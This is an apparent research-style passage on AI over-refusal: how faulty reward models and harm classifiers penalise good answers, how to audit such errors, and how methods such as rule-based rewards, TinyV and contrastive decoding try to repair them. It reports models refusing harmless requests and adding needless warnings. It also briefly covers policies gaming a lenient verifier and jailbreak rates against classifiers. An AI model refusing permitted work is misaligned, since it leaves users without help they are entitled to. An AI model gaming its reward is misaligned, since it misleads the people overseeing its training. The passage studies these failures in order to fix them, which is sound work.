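0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.30 ± 0.09

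which gives between 2,100 and 3,900 wrong blocks. Reading 400 requests instead of 100 would halve the width of the range.

The sample has to be random. Reviewers who pick suspicious-looking blocks will probably find more mistakes per hour, but they can't use their count to estimate the number of mistakes in all 10,000.

A small sample can easily miss a rare kind of mistake. If 1% of the blocked requests are about poisons in fiction, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 contains none of them. Even if reviewers found no harmless requests among the 100, the filter could have wrongly blocked about 300 of the 10,000.

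When the refusals come from the policy itself, reviewers should randomly sample those refusals, including the ones that got full marks. Reading low-scoring responses won't help, because the policy has stopped writing the good answers that got low scores. For each refused request that the reviewers judge harmless, the developer gets a good answer from another source and scores it. A low score means that the scorer still penalizes good answers to that request. A high score suggests another cause, such as an older version of the scorer or caution that spread from correctly labeled examples.

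Wrong penalties are easier to find if sampling starts before the behavior disappears. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small second verifier during training. The second verifier's verdicts give a running estimate of how often the checker rejects correct answers.

### When reading a rejected case isn't enough

Sometimes a reviewer can't tell from the case alone whether the rejection was right. A payment with a stolen card can look just like an honest one, and the fraud is discovered only if the payment goes through and the cardholder disputes it. Stripe therefore let through some payments that it would normally have blocked.

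Manapat illustrates the method with invented numbers. Of a million payments, 100,000 have a fraud score high enough to block. The company lets through a random 5% of them, or 5,000, and 1,000 turn out to be legitimate. Each payment it lets through represents 20 that would normally be blocked, so the usual policy would block about 20,000 legitimate payments. This estimate is expensive to get because the other 4,000 payments are fraudulent.

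To reduce the cost, Stripe let through more payments near the cutoff, where the model was unsure, and very few with the highest fraud scores. If the company lets payment i through with probability pᵢ, each legitimate one counts as 1/pᵢ payments:

estimated wrong blocks = sum of 1/pᵢ over the legitimate payments let through

A legitimate payment with a 20% chance of getting through counts as five, and one with a 1-in-10,000 chance counts as 10,000. Stripe's first estimates varied widely because a single payment of the second kind could add 10,000 to the total.

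This approach is weakest when a scorer's most extreme scores are wrong. Suppose a harm classifier gives its highest risk score to 5,000 harmless requests because they all contain the word "kill", and the service lets through one in 10,000 requests with that score. There is a 61% chance that none of the 5,000 gets through, in which case the estimate is zero. If any get through, the estimate is at least 10,000.

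Manapat also warns that the cases must be independent. A fraudster may try the same card ten times, so Stripe would have to allow or block the whole session. The same applies to a user who rewords a blocked request several times.

Letting requests through at random is hard to justify for a filter against biological weapons. If 70% of the 10,000 blocked requests in the earlier example were harmful, releasing a random 5% would mean answering about 350 harmful requests. Reviewers can instead read blocked requests without answering them, although they have to guess at the user's purpose. Testing a scorer used in training is safer still, because no user has to see the responses.

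Lenders seldom approve loans at random, so many researchers have tried to infer whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues had data on randomly approved loans from a lender, Monedo. They compared ten ways of training a scoring model by how well the model separated good borrowers from bad, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ignoring rejected applicants gave 0.80, and the study's own method gave 0.82. Assuming that every rejected applicant would have defaulted gave 0.67, the worst result. A developer makes much the same assumption by treating every blocked request as harmful when training the next classifier.

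Inference helped much more with measuring a model's accuracy than with training it. The study's evaluation method repeatedly draws plausible outcomes for the rejected applicants from an existing estimate of each person's risk, then calculates the model's accuracy on all applicants. Its estimates were typically off by 0.01 on the same scale, compared with 0.12 for tests on accepted applicants only. In simulations it was more accurate than those tests even when the risk estimates were poor, but the researchers had degraded the estimates with random errors and uniform shifts. If the estimates came from a scorer that always overrates the danger of one subject, the method would probably repeat that error.

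### How many rejections to test

Research on apple tasting, the game in which a learner can check an apple only by tasting it, gives rules for how often to test. Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, use an algorithm called STAP, which Helmbold and colleagues published in 2000. When STAP predicts that an apple is bad, it tastes the apple anyway with probability

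√((m + 1) / t)

where m is the number of mistakes so far and t is the number of apples tasted so far. After three mistakes in 400 tastings, it would test 10% of the apples it expects to be bad. If it made no more mistakes, the share would fall to 1% after 40,000 tastings. New mistakes push the share back up.

Helmbold and colleagues also showed how to add such tests to a learner designed to see every correct label. As Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Apple Tasting*, the expected number of mistakes is then at most

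M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

- T is the total number of apples.
- M₊ is the most bad apples the original learner would ever taste by mistake if it saw every label.
- M₋ is the most good apples it would ever discard by mistake under the same conditions.

A rough calculation shows where the second term comes from. If the learner tests each apple it would otherwise discard with probability p, it wastes at most pT tests on bad apples. It may also have to discover M₋ errors, and it discards about 1/p good apples before a test exposes each one. The wasted tests and discarded good apples add up to about pT + M₋/p, which is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T × M₋).

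With M₊ = 10, M₋ = 4 and 10,000 apples, the best p is 2% and the bound is 410 mistakes, compared with 14 for a learner that gets every label. With a million apples, the best p falls to 0.2% and the bound rises to 4,010 mistakes, which is 0.4% of the apples, down from 4.1%.

The number of mistakes a learner makes while testing depends on what it is looking for. If only one of endlessly many kinds of apple is bad, the learner can taste everything and make a single mistake. If only one kind is good, it has to keep testing apples that are nearly all bad, and Raman and colleagues' results imply that its mistakes grow in proportion to √T, where T is the number of apples presented. Finding one harmless type of request in a field where almost everything deserves refusal is more like looking for the one good kind of apple.

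The bound also assumes that some rule available to the learner labels every apple correctly. Reviewers often disagree about harm, so a real filter is closer to the agnostic setting, where labels can be noisy. Raman and colleagues proved that if the set of possible rules isn't too complex, a learner in that setting can keep the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best available rule from growing faster than roughly √T.

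A company that stores blocked requests can also choose which ones to review first. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) shows that choosing the order can greatly reduce mistakes for some sets of rules. But mistakes still grow roughly as √T when labels are noisy, and also, by the paper's criteria, in the case of the single good kind.

Brantley and colleagues' system labels words in text. A simple rule proposes each label, and a classifier predicts whether an expert would disagree. The system normally refers a word to the expert only if the classifier predicts disagreement. Because some labels were much more common than others, the team counted mistakes separately for each label. A filter's reviewers could do the same for each subject, so that thousands of correct blocks in computer security don't reduce the testing of blocks in biology.

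### Prompts that differ only in risk

Matched prompts can show what affects a scorer's ratings. In this invented example, a reward model scores an answer and a refusal for each of three prompts.

| Prompt | Score for answering | Score for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| How do I stop a Python process? | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| How do I kill my neighbor? | 0.1 | 0.9 |

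The first two prompts carry the same risk, so they should get similar scores. Instead, the scores for the first resemble those for the third, even though the two share only the word "kill". The result from one set of prompts could be a fluke, but the same pattern across 50 different programming questions would be strong evidence that the scorer penalizes the word.

The protein-design prompts in RefusalBench vary the risk in a similar way, but the benchmark tests finished systems. Running both answers and refusals to such prompts through the scorer would test more directly for wrong penalties.

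It is hard to change only the risk. Replacing a human protein with a bacterial toxin also changes how familiar the subject is, and a scorer might react to that. The larger limitation is that someone has to suspect the word or subject before writing the prompts.

### Watching a behavior disappear

Developers can also count how often the policy shows certain behaviors during training, such as refusing medical questions, admitting uncertainty or answering in a given language. If each training step produces 512 responses, a behavior that occurs in 5% of them appears about 26 times per step, and a fall to half that rate would soon be obvious. At 0.1%, it appears about once every two steps, which leaves few examples to study. If developers start counting early, they can tell which checkpoint to go back to for more.

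Overall accuracy can hide such losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models trained to agree with their own most common answers. Across three models, 21.6% of problems were lost during training and only 0.7% were newly learned, yet the average accuracy of a single attempt stayed flat or rose. Those losses didn't come from wrong penalties by an outside verifier, but they show why Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting results by problem and by category. Similarly, the policy that learned to answer arithmetic problems in Chinese ended with good accuracy, but counting its responses by language would have revealed the change right away.

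A decline in a behavior doesn't by itself show that the scorer made a mistake, since training is supposed to remove bad behaviors. A developer could have people rate a sample of responses with and without the behavior, then compare the advantages of responses that were rated equally good. If good answers that admit uncertainty have an average advantage of −0.4 and equally good confident answers have +0.2, the scorer is probably penalizing the admission. If the advantages are about equal, the behavior may be disappearing because other good responses are replacing it.

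### Complaints and appeals

Complaints can reveal problems that developers never thought to test for. In Manapat's talk, a business complains about a high false-positive rate because its known good customers keep reporting failed payments. Users complained about Fable 5's broad filters within days of its launch.

The number of complaints is a poor measure of the number of mistakes. If a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 requests from professional biologists and 5% of those blocks lead to complaints, the company gets 50 complaints. If it also wrongly blocks 2,000 requests from students and only 1% of those blocks lead to complaints, the company gets 20. Judged by complaints, the biologists' problem looks 2.5 times as large as the students', when it is actually half as large. Users who stop asking have no more requests to block, so a later random review of blocked requests will miss them too.

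People can complain only about mistakes they notice. A refusal is obvious, but an answer that leaves out a useful detail may seem complete. Fable 5's original limits on help with developing frontier models took effect without notice, so a user who got a weaker answer would have had little reason to suspect a safeguard. An appeal process has the same weakness, because users must know about a decision before they can appeal it.

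### AI reviewers can share the scorer's mistakes

Human review is slow, so developers often ask another language model to judge the cases, but that model can miss the errors they are looking for. In the example of 10,000 blocked requests, 30 of the 100 sampled requests were harmless. If an AI judge makes the same mistake as the filter on 10 of those, it will count only 20 as harmless. The estimate then falls from 3,000 wrong blocks to 2,000, with a 95% range of about 1,200 to 2,800. This range excludes the original estimate because it accounts for chance in choosing the sample but not for a reviewer's mistakes.

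Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. To measure how much independent information the panel provided, Kohli used

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

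where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would provide only about 2.6 effective votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Established methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

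The test set deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But Kohli also found only about two effective votes on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses.

A judge from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the scorer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the paper found no publicly stated connection between them. It also found that more accurate models tend to make more strongly correlated errors, so replacing a weak judge with a strong one may make the audit less independent of a strong scorer.

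A human check of the judges' verdicts has to cover the answers they called incorrect as well as those they called correct. In the *TinyV* study of mathematics checkers, researchers checked 200 rejected answers by hand, all of which both AI judges had called correct. The check showed that those verdicts were reliable, but not how many correct answers the judges had missed among the other rejected answers.

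### Errors concentrated on hard problems

An audit can also miss wrong penalties if it covers mostly easy cases. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. Suppose an auditor collects 100 correct responses, 95 to the easiest problems and five to the hardest. GPT-4o would reject about three of them, and the auditor might conclude that a 3% error rate is good enough. But GPT-4o would still reject about half of the correct responses to the hardest problems, where the policy has the most to learn.

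The team avoided this by sampling 5,000 correct responses at each of four levels of difficulty, measured by how often 15 models solved each problem. A verifier without a reference answer often solves the problem itself and compares the results, so it may reject a correct response if its own solution is wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrong rejections contained such a mistake.

A stronger AI judge may not be enough to find wrong penalties. On hard mathematics problems, verifiers improved little as they became better at solving problems themselves, and their accuracy leveled off at about 65%, where 50% is chance. For these problems, an auditor needs trusted reference answers or human experts.

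### Behaviors nobody thought to check

Matched prompts and behavior counts both depend on someone first suspecting a particular penalty. If nobody suspects that a scorer penalizes answers containing folk remedies, nobody will write prompts about folk remedies or count the answers that include them. Random review doesn't require a prior suspicion, but it can easily miss a rare category.

A developer could look for wrong penalties by comparing responses from an early and a late checkpoint to the same prompts. They might train a simple classifier to tell which checkpoint wrote a response, then read the early responses it identifies most confidently. These would show which early behavior has changed most, even if nobody had a name for it, and people could judge whether the policy should have kept it. The comparison can't find a good behavior that was already missing from the early checkpoint,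 perhaps because an earlier round of training with the same scorer had removed it.

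## How can the training signal and the lost behavior be repaired?

The developer has to correct the scorer, then get the model to produce the missing behavior often enough for the corrected scorer to reward it. Correcting the scorer alone may change very little, because an answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses. If the developer restores the behavior but keeps the faulty scorer, the next round of training will penalize it again.

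### Scoring by explicit rules

Developers usually write instructions for raters, and a reward model then infers the instructions from the ratings. Details can get lost on the way, as when OpenAI's raters supplied too few examples of bad refusals. Mu and colleagues avoid this by applying the instructions directly during reinforcement learning. Their method, *rule-based rewards*, works as follows:

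1. Researchers write propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language".
2. They write rules that rank combinations of propositions for each type of request. If a request calls for a firm refusal, the ideal response has a short apology and a statement of inability, without judgmental language. If the request is harmless, a refusal is unacceptable.
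3. A language model grades each proposition. Its probability of answering "yes" becomes one of the φ terms in the total reward. The team tuned the grading prompts by hand on 518 responses that it had labeled itself.
4. Another model writes four responses of known quality to each training prompt. For a request that calls for refusal, these might be one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the forbidden content.
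5. A program fits the weights so that the total reward ranks the four responses correctly.
6. The policy trains on the reward model's score plus the weighted sum of the φ terms.

For each pair of responses, the fitting program minimizes

max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

where R is the total reward. If the better response scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.5, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the gap is at least 1. There are at most 23 weights for each type of request, so the fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop.

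This setup also lets developers check the reward before training a policy. The team counted how often the total reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one. On harmless prompts, this happened in 1.5% of comparisons with the largest grader and 32.7% with the smallest. A developer who saw the second figure could replace the grader before using it in training.

In the main test, the team adds a rule-based model to its blind comparison of the human-feedback and helpfulness-only models. All three are similar in size to GPT-4.

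| Training | No disallowed content | Harmless prompts answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, 2ab / (a + b). The rule-based model scored higher on F1 than the human-feedback model only because it refused less often. The human-feedback model was safer. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chat logs, it produced disallowed content 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the rule-based model.

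Which model is better depends on how bad each error is. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful, and we use the refusal rates in the table and the error rates from the chat logs. The rule-based model does less total harm if a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, but the human-feedback model does less if a harmful answer is 999 times as bad.

Rules can also correct a reward model that favors refusals. For a smaller policy, adding them to the human-feedback reward model raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 75.3% to 91.7%, but lowered the share of responses without disallowed content from 99.3% to 96.2%. Adding the rules to another reward model, trained on outdated safety data, reduced over-refusal by about 10 percentage points and improved safety.

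Another experiment suggests that a good scorer works better alongside good examples. The team normally fine-tuned the policy on the ideal responses from step 4 first. When it skipped this fine-tuning but kept the rules, needless refusals rose from 6.3% to 11.2%, while safety improved slightly. But the starting model already answered nearly all harmless prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether rules or examples can bring back a lost behavior.

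Mu and colleagues acknowledge that rules are harder to write for subjective tasks, such as judging an essay. Rules also cover only what their writers thought of. If nobody writes a proposition about folk remedies, the reward model's bias against them can still affect the total reward.

### Checking rejected answers again

A repair that needs less compute keeps the existing scorer and adds a second check on the answers it rejects. For mathematics, *TinyV* fine-tunes a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 examples, half correct answers and half incorrect. During training, the rule-based checker grades every response, and the small model rechecks only those the rule-based checker rejects. If the small model classifies a rejected answer as correct, the answer gets full reward.

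The second check adds about 6% to the cost of training. It matters most early in training, when correct answers are rare. The rule-based checker then found no correct response for about 50% of the problems. Larger language models regraded the same responses and found none for only about 35%. The checker's errors had therefore left about 15% of problems without a reward to learn from.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved by two models after training with the rule-based checker alone, and with the second check added.

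| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 → 68.7 | 62.7 → 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 → 73.4 | 79.8 → 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 → 43.4 | 48.2 → 53.0 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 → 32.4 | 38.0 → 37.0 |

The clear gains are on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that the researchers chose because their answers are hard to check. Scores on the other three tests mostly changed by about a point in either direction. Language models graded HardVerify-Math, while the rule-based checker graded the other three tests and may have missed some of the improvement there.

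Developers could instead train only on problems whose answers are easy to check. When the researchers tried this, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math, lower than in the run with the faulty checker. This approach avoided the checker's errors, but it gave the model no practice on problems whose answers are harder to check.

A second check of rejected answers can't add wrong penalties, but it can reward some incorrect answers. Suppose the first checker rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no incorrect ones, so J, the difference in average reward between correct and incorrect answers, is 0.90. If the second check recovers 90% of the wrongly rejected answers, 1% of correct answers are still rejected.

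- If it accepts 5% of incorrect answers, J rises to 1 − 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.94.
- If it accepts 15% of them, J falls to 1 − 0.15 − 0.01 = 0.84.

The second result could be worse than it looks, because a policy may learn to produce answers that the second check wrongly accepts. This risk is more serious for a harm classifier, where a mistake by the second check would reward a harmful answer. *TinyV* tested only mathematics, so it provides no figures for refusals of harmless or harmful requests.

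The second check also works only on answers the policy still gives, so it can prevent a good answer from disappearing but can't bring back one that is already gone.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If a developer knows how often a verifier makes each kind of mistake, for example from a random review of its decisions, they can adjust the rewards without changing the verifier. Cai and colleagues proposed two ways to do this in 2025. One replaces the recorded reward r with

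(r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

where ρ⁺ is again the rate of wrong rewards and ρ⁻ the rate of wrong penalties. If a verifier rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts no incorrect ones, an accepted answer now earns 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Correct answers then earn 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 on average, as the designer intended.

In ordinary GRPO, this correction has no effect if the error rates are the same for every response. It shifts and stretches all the rewards in a group equally, and GRPO removes both changes when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The correction has some effect in Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, because larger rewards have more weight relative to the KL penalty. It is more useful if the error rates vary between responses, for instance if the verifier rejects fractions more often than decimals.

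The other correction needs only the rate of wrong penalties. It gives each accepted response a weight of ρ⁻ and each rejected response a weight of −(1 − ρ⁻). With a rate of 20%, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. A correct answer has an average weight of

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

while an incorrect answer, which this verifier always rejects, gets −0.8. Correct answers are therefore not pushed down on average. They become more likely because the incorrect ones become less likely.

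Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on noisy mathematics rewards without a correction, and its score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. The harm had therefore spread beyond mathematics, though this result concerns accuracy, not refusals. Gupta and Joshi also warn that researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of verifier error.

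Knowing the average error rate does little to correct a systematic error. Suppose a harm classifier wrongly flags 1% of good answers, and all the wrongly flagged answers are about poisons in detective novels. Correcting for a 1% rate raises the reward for unflagged answers from 1 to about 1.01 and leaves the reward for flagged answers at 0. To raise it, the developer would need the error rate for that subject, and a developer who knew that rate could probably fix the classifier directly.

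### Judging the answer instead of the topic

A classifier that reacts to the topic of a request treats a safety warning about a poison much like a recipe for it. In 2025, OpenAI described *safe-completions*, a training method that judges the harm in the response. It penalizes unsafe responses more heavily when the harm is more serious, and rewards safe ones for being helpful. A response can help by answering the whole question, answering only the safe part, or declining and offering a useful alternative.

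A simple way to combine the two goals is to score safety and helpfulness from 0 to 1 and multiply them. With invented scores for a question about an explosive chemical, the results might be:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Safe general explanation | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A reward for safety alone would give the refusal and the explanation the same score. Multiplying safety by helpfulness gives the explanation a higher score, so refusing is no longer an easy way to earn full reward, and the incentive that made harm classifiers risky sources of reward is gone. But if the classifier wrongly gives the explanation a safety score of 0, the refusal earns the higher reward.

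OpenAI reported that the method made models safer and more helpful, especially on dual-use questions, and used it in GPT-5. The method doesn't seem to have ended over-refusal in the company's products. GPT-5.5 still refused more than half of the benign prompts in RefusalBench, although a separate filter may have caused some of those refusals.

Anthropic has worked to make filters that are separate from the model more precise. Its *constitutional classifiers*, introduced in 2025, learn from artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The list includes harmless requests close to the boundary, so the training examples cover both sides of it. An early prototype resisted attacks but refused too many harmless requests. In automated tests, a later version reduced the jailbreak success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary user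 traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

A 2026 successor evaluates each response together with the conversation that led to it. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more, much as TinyV rechecks only rejected answers. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05% of production traffic.

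As with Fable 5's filters, a low average refusal rate can hide a very high rate in one field. This kind of classifier will also be too broad if its list is too broad. If a developer used the same classifier as a reward, narrowing the list would also reduce wrong penalties in training, though it can't undo refusals the model has already learned.

### Showing the model good answers

Once the scorer is accurate, the model needs to produce answers for it to reward. Supervised examples can help even if the model never gives such answers, because the developer supplies the text. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a good answer from 0.001 to 0.05. The chance that a group of eight responses includes at least one rises from 0.8% to

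1 − (1 − 0.05)⁸ ≈ 34%

Reinforcement learning would then need about 100 groups, instead of about 4,400, for an even chance of reviving the behavior, based on the threshold from the key-and-hammer game. This is only a rough estimate of how much a few examples might help.

Several studies have tried to change how a model handles borderline harmless prompts:

- Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, add examples of good answers to the training data.
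- Lu and colleagues teach the model to separate harmful prompts from borderline ones before safety training begins.
- *Refuse without Refusal* removes stock refusal phrases from the safety examples.
- Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, leave the model as it is and change how it chooses words.

All four tested a Llama 3 or 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The table compares each method with the same setup without it.

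| Method | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from FalseReject | OR-Bench: 44.6% → 64.7% | Sorry-Bench: 94.7% → 95.6% |
| Contrastive refinement | OR-Bench: 59% → 85% | Five tests: 93% → 91% |
| Reasons without refusal phrases | XSTest: 39% → 71% | MaliciousInstruct: 98% → 94% |
| Adaptive contrastive decoding | OR-Bench: 32.8% → 69.1% | Three tests: 99.3% → 99.1% |

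The rows can't be used to rank the methods because the starting models and the definitions of an answer differ. FalseReject counts a partial answer as a success, while *Refuse without Refusal* counts many partial or overcautious answers as refusals.

FalseReject contains about 15,000 training prompts, in 44 categories, that sound dangerous but aren't. One language model wrote the prompts, and another judged whether they were really unsafe. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of several test models refused it and a further check found it harmless. Each prompt comes with a response that identifies the safe and unsafe readings of the request, answers the safe one in detail, and explains the concerns about the other.

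Zhang and colleagues mixed 1,300 of these examples with 12,000 general ones and fine-tuned pretrained models that had not been through safety training. On FalseReject's own test, the Llama model's score rose from 57.4% to 98.8%, about twice its gain on OR-Bench. The same process generated both the training and test prompts for FalseReject, so OR-Bench is the better guide to new requests. Qwen2.5-7B's score on OR-Bench rose from 53.3% to 77.5%, and the model became slightly safer on Sorry-Bench.

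The examples may replace some refusals with another form of overcaution. Every response in the training data discusses possible misuse and ends with a reminder to be careful. A model that imitates them could add a warning to its answer to an innocent question about kitchen knives and still get a perfect score on this test. Developers who want direct answers would need to include some examples without warnings.

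In models trained on long reasoning examples, the main problem was too little caution. The Llama version already answered 98.3% of the OR-Bench prompts but handled only 17.1% of the harmful requests in AdvBench safely. Adding FalseReject examples with reasoning raised both figures to 100%. The examples apparently taught the model to distinguish safe from unsafe readings, even though all of their prompts were harmless.

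### Separating similar prompts before safety training

Lu and colleagues propose *contrastive refinement* to make a model represent harmful and borderline prompts differently before it learns to refuse. Using 250 borderline prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones, they trained the model to give prompts of the same kind similar hidden states at a middle layer, and prompts of different kinds dissimilar ones. Pairs that were hard to separate had a stronger effect on the training. They then applied ordinary safety training.

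The method also raised the share of OR-Bench prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 34% to 71%, while the model's safety score fell from 95% to 94%. The XSTest results are less useful because the training used XSTest prompts.

Adding the same 250 prompts, paired with helpful answers, to ordinary safety training was less effective. Llama stayed at 59% on OR-Bench and Qwen reached 53%. The benefit therefore came mainly from how the researchers used the prompts. GOAL includes a similar step.

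Refining the model this way can reduce refusals but make its answers somewhat worse. An AI judge preferred the refined Llama model's responses to those of the ordinary safety-trained model in 46% of comparisons. The refined model's score on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science knowledge, fell from 45% to 39%.

### Teaching reasons without refusal phrases

*Refuse without Refusal* changes only the wording of the safety examples. The researchers removed the refusal statement and kept the reason for refusing. They then fine-tuned pretrained models on 256 of these examples and 1,024 general ones.

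Llama refused to explain how to blow up a balloon after training on the usual format, but gave instructions after training on reasons alone. It still responded with a warning to a question about blowing up a house. Mistral-7B also improved, answering 75% of XSTest prompts, up from 49%, but it complied with 6% of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, up from none.

More specific reasons reduced over-refusal further. Llama answered 80% of the XSTest prompts when the example named the dangerous act, such as counterfeiting money, and 66% when the example used the vague phrase "this kind of behavior".

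An experiment with individual words helps explain why. The researchers restored the refusal phrase only in the roughly 51 training examples whose prompts contained the word "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless "shoot" prompts, such as questions about photography, down from 88% without the phrase. Its results for harmless prompts about drugs and stealing didn't change. Since the prompts and reasons were the same in both versions, the added phrase must have made the model more likely to refuse prompts containing the word.

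Even starting every safety example with "Thank you for asking!" had a similar effect, reducing the share of XSTest prompts answered from 71% to 44%. Using 15 different refusal phrases helped somewhat (55% answered), but less than leaving refusal phrases out.

A developer can use the same idea without any training. When the researchers put five example conversations in the prompt of an untuned Llama model, removing the refusal phrases raised the share of XSTest prompts it answered from 52% to 81%. Compliance with harmful requests rose slightly, from 4% to 6% on AdvBench and from 3% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct.

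### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the whole response gets a single reward and sensible reasoning leads to a needless refusal, a reward of 0 makes both the reasoning and the refusal less likely. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) give the reasoning and the answer separate rewards in their model, SEAR.

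On harmful prompts, one reward encourages the model to explore unsafe readings of the request in its reasoning, up to a limit, and the other encourages a safe final answer. The reasoning and the final answer are each compared only with the same part of the other responses, so each gets its own advantage. On harmless prompts, the reward is for helpfulness. A model that has considered several readings should be less likely to refuse just because one is harmful.

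When Kim and Kumar added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole response, the model became less helpful on harmless prompts during training. It stayed helpful when they kept the rewards separate.

SEAR has 1.5 billion parameters. Kim and Kumar measured its compliance with harmless prompts from XSTest, FalseReject and a third benchmark, and its resistance to two kinds of jailbreak. They combined the results as

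√((safety² + compliance²) / 2)

SEAR's combined score for safety and compliance was 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model trained with a single reward based on the safety of its answers. The combined score doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer refusals. It is also slightly higher for uneven results, since a model with 100% safety and 80% compliance would score 0.906, compared with 0.900 for one with 90% on both.

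### Changing the choice of words while answering

The last approach doesn't retrain the model. Qi and colleagues observed that when a model refuses a harmless request, its candidates for the first token often still include words that could begin an answer. In one example, Qwen3-8B refused to answer a question about killing someone in a video game. Its most likely first token was "I", with a probability of 60.8%, while "Sure" had 0.41%.

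Their method, *adaptive contrastive decoding*, runs the model on the request twice, once normally and once with the instruction "Please refuse to answer me!" The difference between the two sets of probabilities shows which tokens the instruction makes more likely, and these are mostly the beginnings of refusals. The method then decides what to do with them:

- If both runs favor the same token, and the normal run is nearly as confident as the other, the request is probably harmful. The method makes refusal tokens more likely.
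- Otherwise, it makes them less likely.

It repeats this for the first few tokens, which largely determine whether the response will be a refusal.

The adaptive step preserves safety. SelfCD, an earlier method that always suppresses refusal tokens, cut Llama's average refusal rate on three sets of harmless prompts from 32.6% to 19.9%, but it also cut refusals of harmful requests from 99.3% to 91.5%. With the adaptive method, Llama refused only 16.6% of the harmless prompts and still refused 99.1% of harmful requests. The adaptive method also cut needless refusals from 41.2% to 33.0% in Gemma 2 and from 14.8% to 7.9% in Qwen3, and both models refused slightly more harmful requests than before.

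The method works only if a helpful answer is still likely enough for the model to choose. Qi and colleagues also use a standard rule that discards tokens with less than 1% of the top token's probability. Applied to the video-game example, the rule would set the cutoff at about 0.61% and discard "Sure", but it would keep "It" and "Kill", which could still begin an answer. If training had made every helpful opening as rare as "Sure", suppressing refusals would be more likely to produce a different refusal, or nonsense, than a good answer.

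### Which repairs reach the cause?

Wrong penalties come from the scorer, so developers can address the cause with rule-based rewards, second checks, corrections for known error rates or better harm classifiers. To write the rules, developers must be able to state the desired behavior precisely. A second check requires a reviewer that makes different mistakes from the first.

Contrastive refinement and training without refusal phrases address a different cause of overcaution, which is caution spreading from correctly labeled examples to harmless requests. They would do little about a reward model that keeps scoring refusals above good answers in later training. FalseReject's examples can fill a gap in the training data, but they can also temporarily hide a reward model's faults by offsetting its push toward refusal. SEAR changes the training signal by rewarding the reasoning separately, but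 its reward for the answer still depends on a harm classifier.

Adaptive contrastive decoding adjusts a model's outputs without changing its weights. The model still tends to refuse without this adjustment, so the service has to apply it in every conversation. This can still be the best choice for a company that uses someone else's model and can't retrain it.

None of these studies tested a repair on a good behavior that wrong penalties had nearly eliminated. FalseReject, contrastive refinement and *Refuse without Refusal* all started from pretrained models that had not yet learned to refuse much. GOAL started from finished chat models, but even the most cautious of them answered 20% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, and the models in the decoding study answered a larger share.

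OpenAI's policy that refused every harmless prompt comes closest, but Mu and colleagues replaced it with a second model and didn't report trying to repair the first. Their experience supports starting again with a better scorer, but doesn't show whether the original policy could have recovered.
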